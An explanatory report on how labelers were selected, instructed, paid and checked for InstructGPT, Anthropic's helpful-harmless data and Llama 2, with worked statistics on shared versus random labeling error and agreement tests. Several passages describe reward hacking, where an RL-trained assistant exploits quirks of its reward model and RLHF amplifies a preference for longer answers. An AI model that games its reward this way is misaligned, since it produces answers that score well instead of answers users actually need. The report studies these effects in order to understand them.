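# How labelers were chosen, instructed and checked for InstructGPT, Anthropic's helpful-harmless data and Llama 2

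## Background: three preference datasets and two kinds of labeling error

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a method of training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 are first trained to predict the next word in text, which for GPT-3 included web pages. A model with only that training often makes things up or ignores what the user asked for. People can say which of two answers they prefer, even though nobody has written down a formula for a good answer that could serve as a training target. Developers who use RLHF collect many of these preferences, train a second model to predict them, and then train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly.

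This report uses "labeler" for anyone paid to compare answers, including people called contractors, crowdworkers or annotators. A comparison is a labeler's judgment that one answer to a prompt is better or worse than another. Labelers make mistakes, and a model trained on their comparisons can learn those mistakes. The harm depends on how many mistakes there are and, more than one might expect, on whether different labelers make the same ones.

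Three papers describe the labelers and their work in unusual detail. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presents OpenAI's InstructGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) covers Meta's Llama 2 models and their chat version.

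### How a comparison becomes training data

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three steps. First, labelers wrote good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, meaning that they continued its training on this smaller, more specific set of texts. Next, a labeler ranked several model answers to the same prompt from best to worst, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. A reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, a score for the answer, instead of a prediction of the next word. In the third step, which involved no labelers, the fine-tuned model produced new answers, the reward model scored them, and the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO adjusted the fine-tuned model toward higher scores.

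Anthropic's labelers chatted with a model rather than writing answers by hand. At each turn they saw two possible answers and picked one to continue the conversation. For the helpfulness data they picked the better answer. For the harmlessness data they did red-teaming, which means trying to make a model say something harmful, and picked the more harmful answer. The researchers then trained their reward model, which they call a preference model, to give the less harmful answer a higher score. Meta's labelers wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and marked how much better their choice was on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure".

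Training a reward model means making a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For a prompt x with one chosen and one rejected answer, the loss is

−log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Applying σ to the gap between the two scores gives the model's probability that a labeler would prefer the chosen answer, and the loss is larger when that probability is lower. If both answers get the same score, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Ouyang and colleagues and Touvron and colleagues both give this loss, and Bai and colleagues also use σ to convert scores into probabilities.

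The companies trained their reward models on different forms of preference data. An OpenAI labeler ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues found that comparisons within a ranking were so strongly correlated that the reward model overfitted when they shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset. They therefore processed all pairs from one prompt together. Meta's researchers tried a version of the loss that subtracts a margin from the difference between the two answers' scores. The margin is larger when the labeler marked the chosen answer as clearly better, which pushes the reward model to score such pairs further apart.

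### The three datasets

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant | Llama 2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
| Paper | Ouyang and colleagues, March 2022 | Bai and colleagues, April 2022 | Touvron and colleagues, July 2023 |
| Purpose | Make GPT-3 follow the instructions of OpenAI's customers | Find out how well RLHF can train a helpful and harmless assistant | A chat model for anyone to download, for research and commercial use |
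| Size | 33,207 training prompts, each with 4 to 9 ranked answers | Helpfulness: 44k base, 52k rejection sampling, 22k online. Harmlessness: 42k base, 2k rejection sampling | 1,418,091 comparisons |
| Released | Model samples and labeling instructions | The comparisons | Model weights (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) |

The dataset sizes are in different units. OpenAI reports the number of prompts, with 26,584 from customers and 6,623 written by labelers. Each prompt produced 6 to 36 pairs, so there were roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, minus the ties, which the researchers dropped. Anthropic reports the number of comparisons, 162,000 in total. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons, so these came from roughly 40,000 conversations.

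Anthropic collected its data in three phases, and labelers chatted with better models in each one. The base phase used a model trained to act as if a set of exemplary dialogues preceded every conversation. In the rejection-sampling phase, an early preference model selected answers from a set of candidates, usually 16. The online phase lasted about five weeks and covered only helpfulness. It used RLHF-trained models, which the researchers updated roughly every week.

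InstructGPT was already a product when its paper came out. In January 2022, OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* that InstructGPT models were now the default on its API, the service through which customers send prompts to its models. The deployed versions used the same human feedback data, so the labelers' choices were shaping the answers that paying customers received. Customers could not inspect those choices, because OpenAI published samples of its models' output and the instructions labelers followed in the final evaluations, but not the labelers' comparisons.

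Bai and colleagues put Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons online with their paper and promised to release the harmlessness comparisons later. Both sets, together called the HH data, were public by July 2023, since Touvron and colleagues list them among the open datasets they used, with 122,387 helpfulness and 43,966 harmlessness comparisons. Meta's researchers trained their safety reward model on all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons along with Meta's own, and they trained their helpfulness reward model on a mix that included Anthropic's and other open-source data. A mistake shared by Anthropic's labelers could therefore have affected Meta's chatbot too.

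### Random error and shared error

Calling a label an error requires a standard for the correct choice. The natural standard is the choice a careful person with enough time and knowledge would make when applying the labeler's criterion, such as "more helpful and honest". For some pairs, neither answer is the correct choice by this standard, because the two are equally good or the preference is a matter of taste, so it makes little sense to call either label an error.

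Random error is a labeler's mistake that is unrelated to the mistakes of others, such as reading too fast or clicking the wrong button. Shared error is a mistake that labelers tend to make in the same direction. Bai and colleagues print an answer that could easily cause one. A user had asked for the etymology of the word "gaol", and the model replied fluently with details that were slightly wrong. The researchers thought most readers would have difficulty noticing the errors without reference material. If labelers without a dictionary had to choose between that answer and an honest "I'm not sure", they would tend to choose the fluent one, and adding more such labelers would not correct the mistake.

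Suppose that five labelers judge the same pair, each errs 20% of the time, and the majority decides. If they err independently, the majority is wrong only when at least three of them err, which happens about 5.8% of the time. With 25 labelers, the figure is about 0.04%. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves the general result, known as Condorcet's jury theorem, that if voters are independent and each is right more often than wrong, the majority's accuracy rises with their number and approaches 100%. But if the labelers all make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, however many labelers there are.

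Real labelers fall somewhere in between. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that the vote share of n voters with a pairwise correlation of γ is as steady as that of n/(1 + (n−1)γ) independent voters. At a correlation of only 0.1, five labelers are equivalent to about three and a half independent ones, and a thousand to about ten. *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?* (2013) had already reached the same upper limit, 1/γ, by a rougher argument. If what the voters have in common only adds noise and never makes them more likely wrong than right, the majority of a large enough group will still be correct, but the group has to be larger. More votes don't help when a common cause tips the whole group toward the wrong answer, as the fluent etymology might.

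Most of the comparisons in the three datasets had a single label, so there was usually no majority vote, and any averaging has to happen inside the reward model, across similar prompts. If the honest answer is better in a large set of similar pairs, but labelers pick the wrong one at random 20% of the time, the loss is smallest when the model gives the honest answers an 80% chance of winning, a lead of about 1.4 points. The lead would be larger without the random errors, but reinforcement learning will still favor honest answers. If 80% of the labels on such questions instead go to the fluent wrong answer, the best-fitting gap is again 1.4 points, but in favor of the wrong answer. More labels from the same people would only bring the reward model closer to that wrong gap.

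Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, examine how stressful working conditions might sway labelers' choices. They have a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but no measurements yet. The statistical part of their argument holds regardless. Effects that scatter around a stable preference average out, but a persistent shift in one direction remains after the labels are combined, even if each labeler's state is independent of the others'.

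There is some evidence that reward models cope with random error. In an experiment reported in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), researchers randomly corrupted a growing share of the labels in a public preference dataset and trained reward models on the result. With 25% of the labels corrupted, the model scored 0.804 on the RewardBench benchmark, still competitive with the model trained on clean labels. With all of them corrupted, it scored 0.532, close to guessing. Scores fell more on reasoning questions than on safety questions. Anthropic also found that, on about 320 comparisons, its largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the labelers did, although it had learned from the labelers' choices. One would expect this if some of the labelers' individual mistakes had averaged out in training. However, Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was poor,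 and the result has no bearing on mistakes that researchers and labelers share.

Reinforcement learning makes shared error matter more because it trains the assistant to produce whatever answers score highest. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, the assistant learns to produce more of that kind. Length is a familiar example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for longer answers already present in the comparisons.

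Bai and colleagues looked for this kind of exploitation by splitting their comparisons in half, training a preference model on each half, and then training an assistant against one model while scoring it with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores, because the assistant had begun to exploit quirks that the other model did not share. The researchers did not consider the test conclusive, since the two models may have failures in common. Both halves came from the same pool of labelers, so a mistake common to the pool would affect both models and would not make their scores diverge.

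### What agreement between labelers reflects

The usual check on labelers is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two people give the same label. It responds to random error and shared error in opposite ways. Let two labelers each have an error rate e on two-way choices, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. They disagree when exactly one of them errs. If their errors are independent this has probability 2e(1−e), and correlation shrinks that by the factor 1−ρ, which gives

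agreement = 1 − 2e(1−e)(1−ρ)

When there are only two possible answers, two labelers who are both wrong have picked the same one, so their shared mistake counts as agreement. If each labeler is wrong 20% of the time, they agree 68% of the time when their mistakes are independent, 84% when their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, and 100% when their mistakes are identical, even though their labels are equally accurate in all three cases.

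The formula does not give a single error rate for a given rate of agreement. Two labelers who agree on 80% of items may each be wrong 11% of the time if their errors are independent, or 28% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The published agreement rates, about 73% among OpenAI's labelers and about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and labelers, are ambiguous in the same way. Resolving the ambiguity requires a separate measurement of how often the labels are wrong, as judged by someone who does not share the labelers' blind spots.

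## How the labelers were selected

OpenAI and Meta chose labelers partly by how often they agreed with the company's researchers, while Anthropic looked at how well they wrote. Both methods can keep out people who would label badly, but candidates in an agreement test get credit for matching the researchers even when the researchers are wrong. Checking writing avoids that problem, but it helps only if good writers are also good judges of AI answers.

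In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documentation of six model families, including OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama, and found few details about how developers select and train labelers. Chalkidis also criticized recent documentation for not disclosing how developers collected human feedback.

### OpenAI's four criteria

OpenAI had previously hired labelers mostly to judge summaries. Its customers' prompts covered many more kinds of task, and some touched on controversial or sensitive subjects. Ouyang and colleagues therefore wanted labelers who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting potentially harmful answers. They judged candidates on four criteria.

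One criterion was agreement with the researchers on which texts were sensitive, meaning that they could provoke strong negative feelings because they were, for instance, toxic, sexual, violent or political. The researchers put together a set of prompts and answers, some of them sensitive, labeled them, and measured how often each candidate gave the same label. Candidates also ranked several model answers to customers' prompts by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.

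The third criterion was how well candidates wrote answers to a small set of sensitive prompts that called for some nuance. The researchers rated each answer from 1 to 7 and averaged the ratings. Finally, candidates said which topics or cultural groups they were comfortable identifying sensitive speech for. OpenAI asked this because it wanted a team that could collectively recognize sensitive content in many areas, but it could not legally hire contractors by demographic criteria.

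The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on flagging, 75% agreement on rankings, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. Because the self-assessment was subjective, the researchers used their own judgment to make the final choice from anonymized data. Everyone who produced training data went through this selection. A separate group, which OpenAI hired to see whether other people shared the first group's preferences, did not. Ouyang and colleagues do not report how many candidates or test items there were, so outsiders cannot tell how selective the test was.

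Three of the four criteria measured candidates against the researchers' judgment. Only the self-assessment could favor someone for knowing more than the researchers, for example about which words a particular group finds insulting. But if such a candidate flagged an insult the researchers had missed, it would have counted as a disagreement in the flagging test.

### Meta's four tests

Meta used a longer series of tests with fixed pass marks, which Touvron and colleagues list in an appendix.

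| Test | What candidates did | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Language skills | Three timed parts on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, 50 minutes in total | 90% on part I to continue, then an average score of 4 on parts II and III |
| Meta's guidelines | 42 questions on sensitive topics and ranking answers, including two written answers | 80% agreement with Meta's criteria, and 4 out of 5 on the written answers |
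| Quality assessment | 31 questions that involved grading answers and ranking different answers to the same prompt | Agreement with the team's preferences on more than 26 questions |
| Answer writing | Answers to at least 6 of 18 prompts | An average score above 4 |

The quality assessment required the most agreement. A candidate had to match the team's answers on at least 27 of 31 questions (87%). Meta first collected answers from different team members, but the paper does not explain how Meta settled disagreements among them.

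With so few questions, luck affects who passes. If each question is an independent draw, a candidate who would agree with the team on 90% of such questions in the long run has about an 81% chance of passing, while one who would agree on 80% still has about a 23% chance. The test separates the two imperfectly, which may be one reason to have several tests.

Meta's pass marks look much stricter than OpenAI's, but the percentages are hard to compare because agreement depends on how difficult the questions are. In an earlier OpenAI project, labelers compared summaries of Reddit posts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the researchers on that project agreed with each other only 73% of the time, with a margin of 4 points, ranging from about 65% for the hardest pairs to about 80% for the easiest. A typical researcher tested on those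 summaries, with a colleague's answers as the key, would have scored close to OpenAI's later cutoff and well below Meta's. A pass mark of 87% makes sense only if the questions are clearer than those comparisons, or if written guidelines settle most of them.

Researchers are unlikely to get a question wrong when it has a clear answer, so a candidate who disagrees with them has probably been careless or has not read the guidelines. Difficult questions are a better test of judgment, but the researchers' own answers to them are the least reliable, so selecting candidates who agree with those answers may select people who make the same mistakes.

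### Anthropic's spot-checks

Bai and colleagues invited workers to chat with their models, then identified the roughly 20 most prolific, who had produced about 80% of the data. They judged these workers mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and did not filter labelers by how often their labels agreed with anyone else's. They drew up a list of "select" workers and stayed in touch with them throughout the project. They vetted workers from a second platform in a similarly light way, and banned a few people who were providing very poor data.

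In the end there were around 30 select workers. Others from the general pool kept contributing, mostly by red-teaming, so the vetting probably shaped the helpfulness data more than the harmlessness data.

The researchers reasoned that people who wrote well and had more interesting discussions with the AI would tend to judge its answers better. Spot-checking someone's writing was also simpler than checking their choices. They hoped that a large and diverse dataset would be about as useful as a smaller, more filtered one. They measured agreement only afterward, which is where the 63% figure comes from.

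Anthropic had considered the more usual approach, in which researchers mix a small set of items with gold labels, which are answers they treat as correct, into everyone's work and give some other items to several people. They then check how often each labeler matches the gold labels and the other labelers. This works best when everyone judges the same kind of item. Anthropic's labelers held open-ended conversations on topics they chose, so the difficulty of the choices varied with the topic, the labeler's writing and the model, which made measurements of quality noisy.

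Bai and colleagues also tried peer review. Labelers read each other's conversations, rated the two answers at each turn, and rated the conversation as a whole. But agreement between author and reviewer was a poor guide to the quality of a conversation. Choosing between answers was harder in more sophisticated conversations, so people who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. If Anthropic had removed labelers with low scores, it would have lost some of the people who asked the most demanding questions. Frequent model updates made agreement even less reliable as a guide, because the answers that labelers had to compare kept changing.

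The researchers then considered using people's performance as reviewers to estimate how good they were as writers, but this measure agreed poorly with their own spot-checks of the conversations. That counts somewhat against the idea that good writers judge well. If it were true, the people whose conversations impressed the researchers should also have done well as reviewers. The evidence is weak, though, because, as before, a good judge who happened to review difficult conversations could get a low score. Bai and colleagues give no figures for this comparison and report no direct test of their conjecture.

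Selecting people for their writing has an advantage over an agreement test, because it does not favor those who share the researchers' opinions about AI answers. But people who write fluently may all care more than others about fluent writing, so they might prefer a polished but slightly wrong answer, like the etymology of "gaol". This is a guess based on the selection method, as Anthropic did not compare its select workers' mistakes with other people's. Relying on only 20 main contributors is also a risk, because one person's unusual preference can recur in thousands of comparisons, and the other labelers' choices only partly dilute it.

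### When the researchers' answers are wrong

An agreement test can favor the worse of two candidates. Suppose a test has 200 items with two possible answers each, the researchers' answer key is wrong on 20 of them, and the cutoff is 75%.

The first candidate is right 80% of the time on every kind of item. On the 180 items where the key is right, the candidate matches it 144 times. On the other 20, where the key is wrong, the candidate matches it only by making a mistake, which happens 4 times. The candidate fails with 148 matches, or 74%.

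The second candidate makes all 20 of the researchers' mistakes and is right on 75% of the remaining items, or 135 of them. That makes 155 matches, a score of 77.5%, so the candidate passes. But only the 135 answers are right, so the candidate's true accuracy is 67.5%. The test has passed this candidate and rejected one who is right 80% of the time.

More generally, let k be the share of items on which the key is wrong, and let b be the share of those items on which the candidate gives the same wrong answer. For items with two possible answers,

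score − true accuracy = k(2b − 1)

The first candidate's score is 6 points too low and the second's is 10 points too high. The error in a score can never be larger than k, so a more accurate key lowers the maximum error. With a key that is wrong on 2% of items, neither score could be off by more than 2 points.

The scores above are averages, and each candidate might do better or worse on an actual test. With 200 items, the first candidate would pass about 40% of the time and the second about 83%. A longer test would make the wrong outcome more certain. With 2,000 items and the same share of mistakes in the key, the first candidate's chance of passing drops to about 14%, while the second is almost sure to pass.

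If a company hires many people like the second candidate, they will all mislabel the same tenth of the items in the training data, and a majority vote will not correct these errors.

The 73% agreement among OpenAI's researchers on summaries gives a rough idea of whether a key could realistically be wrong on 10% of the items. If every disagreement meant that one of them had made a mistake, and the mistakes were independent, each researcher would have been wrong about 16% of the time. Some of the disagreement was surely a matter of taste, which would make the figure lower, but mistakes that the researchers shared would make it higher. Researchers can also improve a key by discussing it. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, the researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, although someone can also be persuaded of a wrong answer in a discussion.

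None of the three companies published its test items along with an independent check of the answers. The example therefore shows what an agreement test can do, not that OpenAI or Meta actually turned away better labelers. It also assumes that a candidate shares all of the researchers' mistakes. Real candidates would share only some of them, so the effect would be smaller.

### The case for agreement tests

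The simplest argument for such tests is that they remove people who don't make an effort. Someone who clicks at random gets about half of the 200 items right and has practically no chance of reaching 75%. Careless labelers mostly add random error, so a company that hires fewer of them needs fewer labels to get the same result.

OpenAI also had a specific reason to care about agreement, because labelers in an earlier project had often disagreed with its researchers. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers trained GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, on labelers' choices among four pieces of text. Two of the researchers later labeled 100 of the same items. On summaries, labelers chose the same option as a researcher 38% of the time and the same option as each other 46% of the time, according to a table in the paper's appendix. The researchers agreed with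 each other 61% of the time, and random choices would agree 25% of the time.

One would expect this pattern if the labelers shared an idea of a good summary that the researchers did not. But the evidence is thin. The 38% has a margin of error of 5 points, and the paper's main text states the agreement between researchers and labelers differently. On another task, choosing the most positive continuation of a text, labelers agreed more with the researchers (44%) than with each other (38%).

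Stiennon and colleagues cite the earlier project's finding that its models wrote summaries that labelers considered good but researchers considered fairly poor, and they wanted to avoid repeating this. They paid new labelers to train on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, the labelers immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who reached a minimum level of speed and agreement, and fired the worst performers during the project. On one set of summaries, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more than the researchers agreed with each other.

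That result came from training, feedback and selection together, so we can't tell from it how much selection contributed. Selection also seems to have limits. When Stiennon and colleagues left out the remaining workers with lower agreement rates, the reward model did not improve, apparently because those workers' labels were still useful enough to keep. Asking three workers and taking their most common label raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected only one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons.

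A different argument is that the researchers may be the best standard available. They wrote the instructions, know what the model is for, and can spend an hour on an item that a labeler has to finish in minutes. If labelers disagree with them about how to apply the instructions, it is usually reasonable to assume the labelers have misunderstood.

How far this argument applies depends on the labelers' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Labelers may extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide independent evidence, for instance about whether an answer is harmful. Or they may have some authority to decide how a model should behave, as representatives of the public. Coyne places InstructGPT in the first category because Ouyang and colleagues write that they are aligning the model to their own preferences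 as researchers. Anthropic's approach fits the second, since its labelers mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

Testing labelers for agreement with the researchers makes sense if they are only supposed to extend the researchers' judgments. But the test is self-defeating if they are supposed to report what a community finds offensive, because it removes people for knowing something the researchers don't. Coyne finds a minor case of this in the InstructGPT test, which selected candidates for both their agreement with the researchers and their ability to recognize sensitive speech for different groups.

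Coyne also discusses designers who themselves want to follow some outside standard. They should select people who are good at following that standard, even if those people sometimes disagree with them. This seems right for factual questions. OpenAI's researchers presumably wanted InstructGPT to give true answers, not just answers they believed. If their answer key marked a false statement as correct, they would want to know, and a candidate who copied the mistake would not be doing what they wanted. On a question of style, such as how formal an email should be, there may be no mistake to copy, and then the test should select candidates who share the researchers' preference.

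Selecting labelers with a test that ignores the researchers' opinions can still change what a model learns. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) filtered two RLHF datasets to remove labelers whose answers were highly inconsistent. The majority's verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing labelers who only added random noise should not move the ratings in any particular direction, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that these labelers' inconsistency was skewed in one direction. The remaining labelers were more consistent, but that does not guarantee that they were right.

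### Hidden test items after hiring

Selection can continue after labelers have started work. Scale AI, which supplies labelers to AI developers, worked with OpenAI on the 2019 GPT-2 project and explained its method in a blog post, *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week* (2019). The post covers that earlier project, not InstructGPT.

OpenAI was training the model while the labels came in, so it wanted each label within 30 minutes, at a rate of about 5,000 an hour. Scale AI normally sent a task to several people and compared their work, but there was no time for that. Instead, it mixed disguised benchmark tasks, whose answers it already had, into the ordinary work. Labelers who did poorly on the benchmarks lost access to the project. When someone's work seemed to be getting worse, the system sent that person more benchmarks. The disguise was imperfect because, as training changed the model's writing,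 the new texts began to look different from the benchmark texts.

To create benchmarks quickly, Scale AI gave a small sample of tasks to several of its most trusted labelers. If nearly all of them chose the same answer, the task became a benchmark with that as the correct answer. The company acknowledged that this favored tasks with clear answers, so the benchmarks did not represent the work as a whole. It considered this acceptable because the aim was to catch malicious or unqualified people while allowing for real differences in preference.

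Requiring consensus screens out most random mistakes but not shared ones. Suppose five trusted labelers judge items with two possible answers. On 5% of the items, something misleads all five. On the others, each labeler errs independently 20% of the time. They will be unanimous on all of the misleading items but on only about a third of the others. If every unanimous item becomes a benchmark, the misleading items will make up about 14% of the benchmarks, nearly three times their share of all items, and each will have the wrong answer marked as correct. Anyone who answers those items correctly will lose points.

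Scale AI ran into a different kind of shared habit. In one task, labelers had to pick the most descriptive of four continuations of a text. The correct answer was so often the longest that someone who always picked the longest could pass the hidden benchmarks and earn much more than by reading carefully. The company noticed that quality had dropped and that labelers were spending less time on each task, so it added benchmarks in which the longest option was wrong and gave them extra weight. Without that fix, the benchmarks would have rewarded labelers for preferring longer answers, and the model would have learned that preference from them.

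The company also checked the benchmarks in two ways. Its quality team reviewed labelers near the cutoff to see whether the system was removing good people or keeping bad ones. Every day, workers also relabeled a small sample that OpenAI's researchers had already labeled, and the system raised an alert if the results were too poor. This second check could reveal a mistake that all the trusted labelers had made, unless the researchers had made it too.

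More recent work has looked for better ways to test labelers on subjective tasks. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that ordinary quality control does not apply to preference data, which usually lacks a true label because people can legitimately prefer different answers. The lack of a true label also makes it hard to tell unusual taste from lack of effort. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes using a reward model to choose the test questions. That would save researchers a lot of work, but if earlier labelers shared a mistake, the reward model could learn it and pass it into the test for the next group.

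## Recruitment platforms, vendors and the people who did the labeling

Where a company looks for labelers largely determines who takes its screening test, and therefore whom it can select. OpenAI and Anthropic both recruited through online marketplaces and published small surveys of their labelers. Meta bought labeling from outside vendors and published almost nothing about the people who did it.

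| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant | Llama 2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Upwork and Scale AI | Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Upwork | Unnamed platforms and vendors |
| Number of labelers | About 40 | About 30 select workers and a larger general pool | Undisclosed |
| Location | Mostly the US and Asia | US for MTurk workers | Undisclosed |
| Pay | Undisclosed | Per task on MTurk, hourly on Upwork | Undisclosed |
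| Survey responses | 19 | 28 select workers, 115 general workers | No survey |

### OpenAI's contractors

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 people to label data for InstructGPT through Scale AI and Upwork, a marketplace where clients hire freelancers directly. They kept the team small because it was easier to communicate closely with a few people who did the work full-time.

Nineteen of these labelers answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Four were Filipino (22%), four Bangladeshi (22%) and three American (17%), and one person came from each of seven other countries. That makes 18 people, so one respondent apparently skipped the nationality question. Fourteen of the 19 were under 35, and 17 had a university degree.

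Ouyang and colleagues describe their labelers as mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Ten respondents called themselves Southeast Asian. Bangladesh is in South Asia, but the results included no South Asian category, so some Bangladeshi respondents may have picked Southeast Asian as the closest option.

The survey is a weak guide to the whole team, because about half of the labelers did not answer. Americans could have made up anywhere from about 8% of the team, if none of the others were American, to about 60%, if all of them were. We also do not know how much each respondent worked, so a country with four labelers could have supplied a tenth of the comparisons or half of them.

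Still, the answers make it unlikely that the labelers resembled the customers whose prompts they judged. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees, which tilted the customer base toward the company's networks. Labelers saw a customer's prompt but not the setting where the answer would appear, so they had to guess what the customer wanted. When a prompt relies on something that most customers know and most labelers don't, many labelers may guess wrong in the same way. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that labelers' backgrounds and beliefs may affect their value judgments, and that the team did not represent everyone the models would affect. They suggest that a minority group's preferences might deserve extra weight when a text particularly affects that group. That would be hard with a team of 40 and, usually, one label per comparison.

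### Anthropic's American crowdworkers

MTurk is Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, open to anyone with an account. Anthropic invited only US-based workers with the "Masters" qualification, which Amazon gives to people with a good record on the site. Bai and colleagues had also tried the general and international MTurk populations, but found the quality of their work considerably lower. This finding came from spot-checks, not a systematic study, so it is unclear whether the other workers judged answers badly or just wrote less fluent English.

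Anthropic recruited about half of its roughly 30 select workers from MTurk and half from Upwork. The general pool consisted of other MTurk workers, who worked less regularly. Anthropic surveyed both groups.

| | Select workers (28) | General workers (115) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 68% | 82% |
| Black | 4% | 9% |
| Asian | 11% | 3% |
| Under 35 | 46% | 25% |
| 45 or older | 11% | 39% |
| College degree or higher | 71% | 64% |

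Only one select worker and one general worker gave their ethnicity as Hispanic, although nearly a fifth of Americans are Hispanic. The counts add up to about one answer per person, so some Hispanic workers may have chosen "White" instead. Only one select worker identified as Black. If a comparison depended on whether a remark would insult Black or Hispanic people, the labeler was therefore very unlikely to belong to that group.

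Labelers recruited from one country can share the same errors, even on ordinary questions. Suppose a user asks when Mother's Day is, and one answer gives the American date in May while the other asks which country the user lives in. Most American labelers would probably consider the first answer correct and more helpful, but in Britain the day usually falls in March. Adding more American labelers would not fix this. OpenAI's more international team might have noticed the problem, though its members could have shared other errors. Neither company measured how often labelers from different countries chose differently.

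The red-teamers may also have been more tolerant of offensive material than other people. Bai and colleagues warned them that they might see upsetting content and frequently invited them to switch to the helpfulness task. This protected the workers, but those most disturbed by the content were presumably the most likely to switch. If they would also have judged harm more strictly, the harmlessness data underrepresents their view.

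### How pay affected the data

Anthropic paid MTurk workers by the task, but could easily pay Upwork workers by the hour. It tried to keep everyone's pay well above California's minimum wage. When workers reported that the rejection-sampling models were slow, it raised the rate for those tasks. It also often gave bonuses to MTurk workers who ran into technical problems.

Payment per task rewards speed even when rates are generous. If a conversation pays $6, a worker who finishes it in 15 minutes earns $24 an hour, and one who finishes in 10 earns $36. Looking up a doubtful claim takes unpaid time, so workers have a financial reason to trust an answer that sounds right. Workers paid by the hour lose no money by checking, but they also have less reason to get through easy comparisons quickly.

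MTurk workers produced about 80% of Anthropic's datasets. Among the select workers, those from MTurk typically made 80–85% of a week's comparisons and those from Upwork made the rest, even though the two groups were about the same size. The average select MTurk worker therefore made four to six times as many comparisons as the average Upwork worker. Bai and colleagues attribute the difference to MTurk workers' tendency to take on more work and to their pay, which encouraged quicker conversations. The paper does not show how much each contributed, which matters because working longer hours need not make anyone less careful.

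Labelers who hurry make some random errors, such as misreading a sentence. They could also make the same errors as each other, because people with little time tend to judge by what they can see at a glance, like length, confidence and tidy formatting. In the GPT-2 project described earlier, some of Scale AI's labelers found that they could earn more by always picking the longest option. Something similar, if less blatant, could have happened on MTurk.

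The problem may have been smaller for Anthropic. Its select workers regularly received high-priority tasks and talked with the researchers every day on Slack, so they had a steady income to lose. But Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on platforms like Upwork, where hourly pay is simple to arrange. They did not compare the accuracy of the two groups' choices. A direct test would give the same pairs of answers to workers on each pay scheme and check whether those on piece rates more often chose fluent but false answers.

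For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues don't report pay rates or say whether they paid by the hour. Of the 19 labelers who answered their survey, 17 agreed that the pay was fair and two were neutral. That is encouraging, but dissatisfied labelers may have been less likely to respond, and labelers who feel fairly paid can still have a reason to rush.

### How few people produced most of Anthropic's data

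A dataset can have more than a hundred contributors and still mostly reflect the habits of a few. At one stage of Anthropic's project, roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data. To see how concentrated that is, let w be a worker's share of all comparisons. The effective number of workers is

effective number = 1 / Σw²

where the sum runs over all workers. If 50 people contribute equally, each share is 0.02, the sum is 0.02, and the effective number is 50. If one person does nearly everything, it is close to 1. The sum also has a simple interpretation, as it is the probability that two comparisons drawn at random (with replacement) come from the same worker.

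Anthropic did not publish individual shares, but the two figures are enough to set an upper limit on the effective number of workers. The sum of the squared shares for the 20 workers is smallest if they all contributed equally, at 4% each, which gives 20 × 0.04² = 0.032. Everyone else's shares can only add to the sum, so the effective number was at most 1/0.032, or about 31, however many people did the remaining 20% of the work.

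The true number was probably lower, because people on these platforms rarely do equal amounts of work. If five of the 20 had produced half of the group's output, the limit would drop to about 23. If one of the 20 had produced a fifth of all the data, it would be about 17. Judging by the weekly figures, the select workers' output seems to have been similarly concentrated. About 15 of them worked on each platform and 80–85% of the comparisons came from MTurk, so the effective number for this group was at most 20 to 22.

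OpenAI's data may have been just as concentrated. The effective number of labelers on a team of 40 is at most 40, and Ouyang and colleagues do not report how the labelers divided the work.

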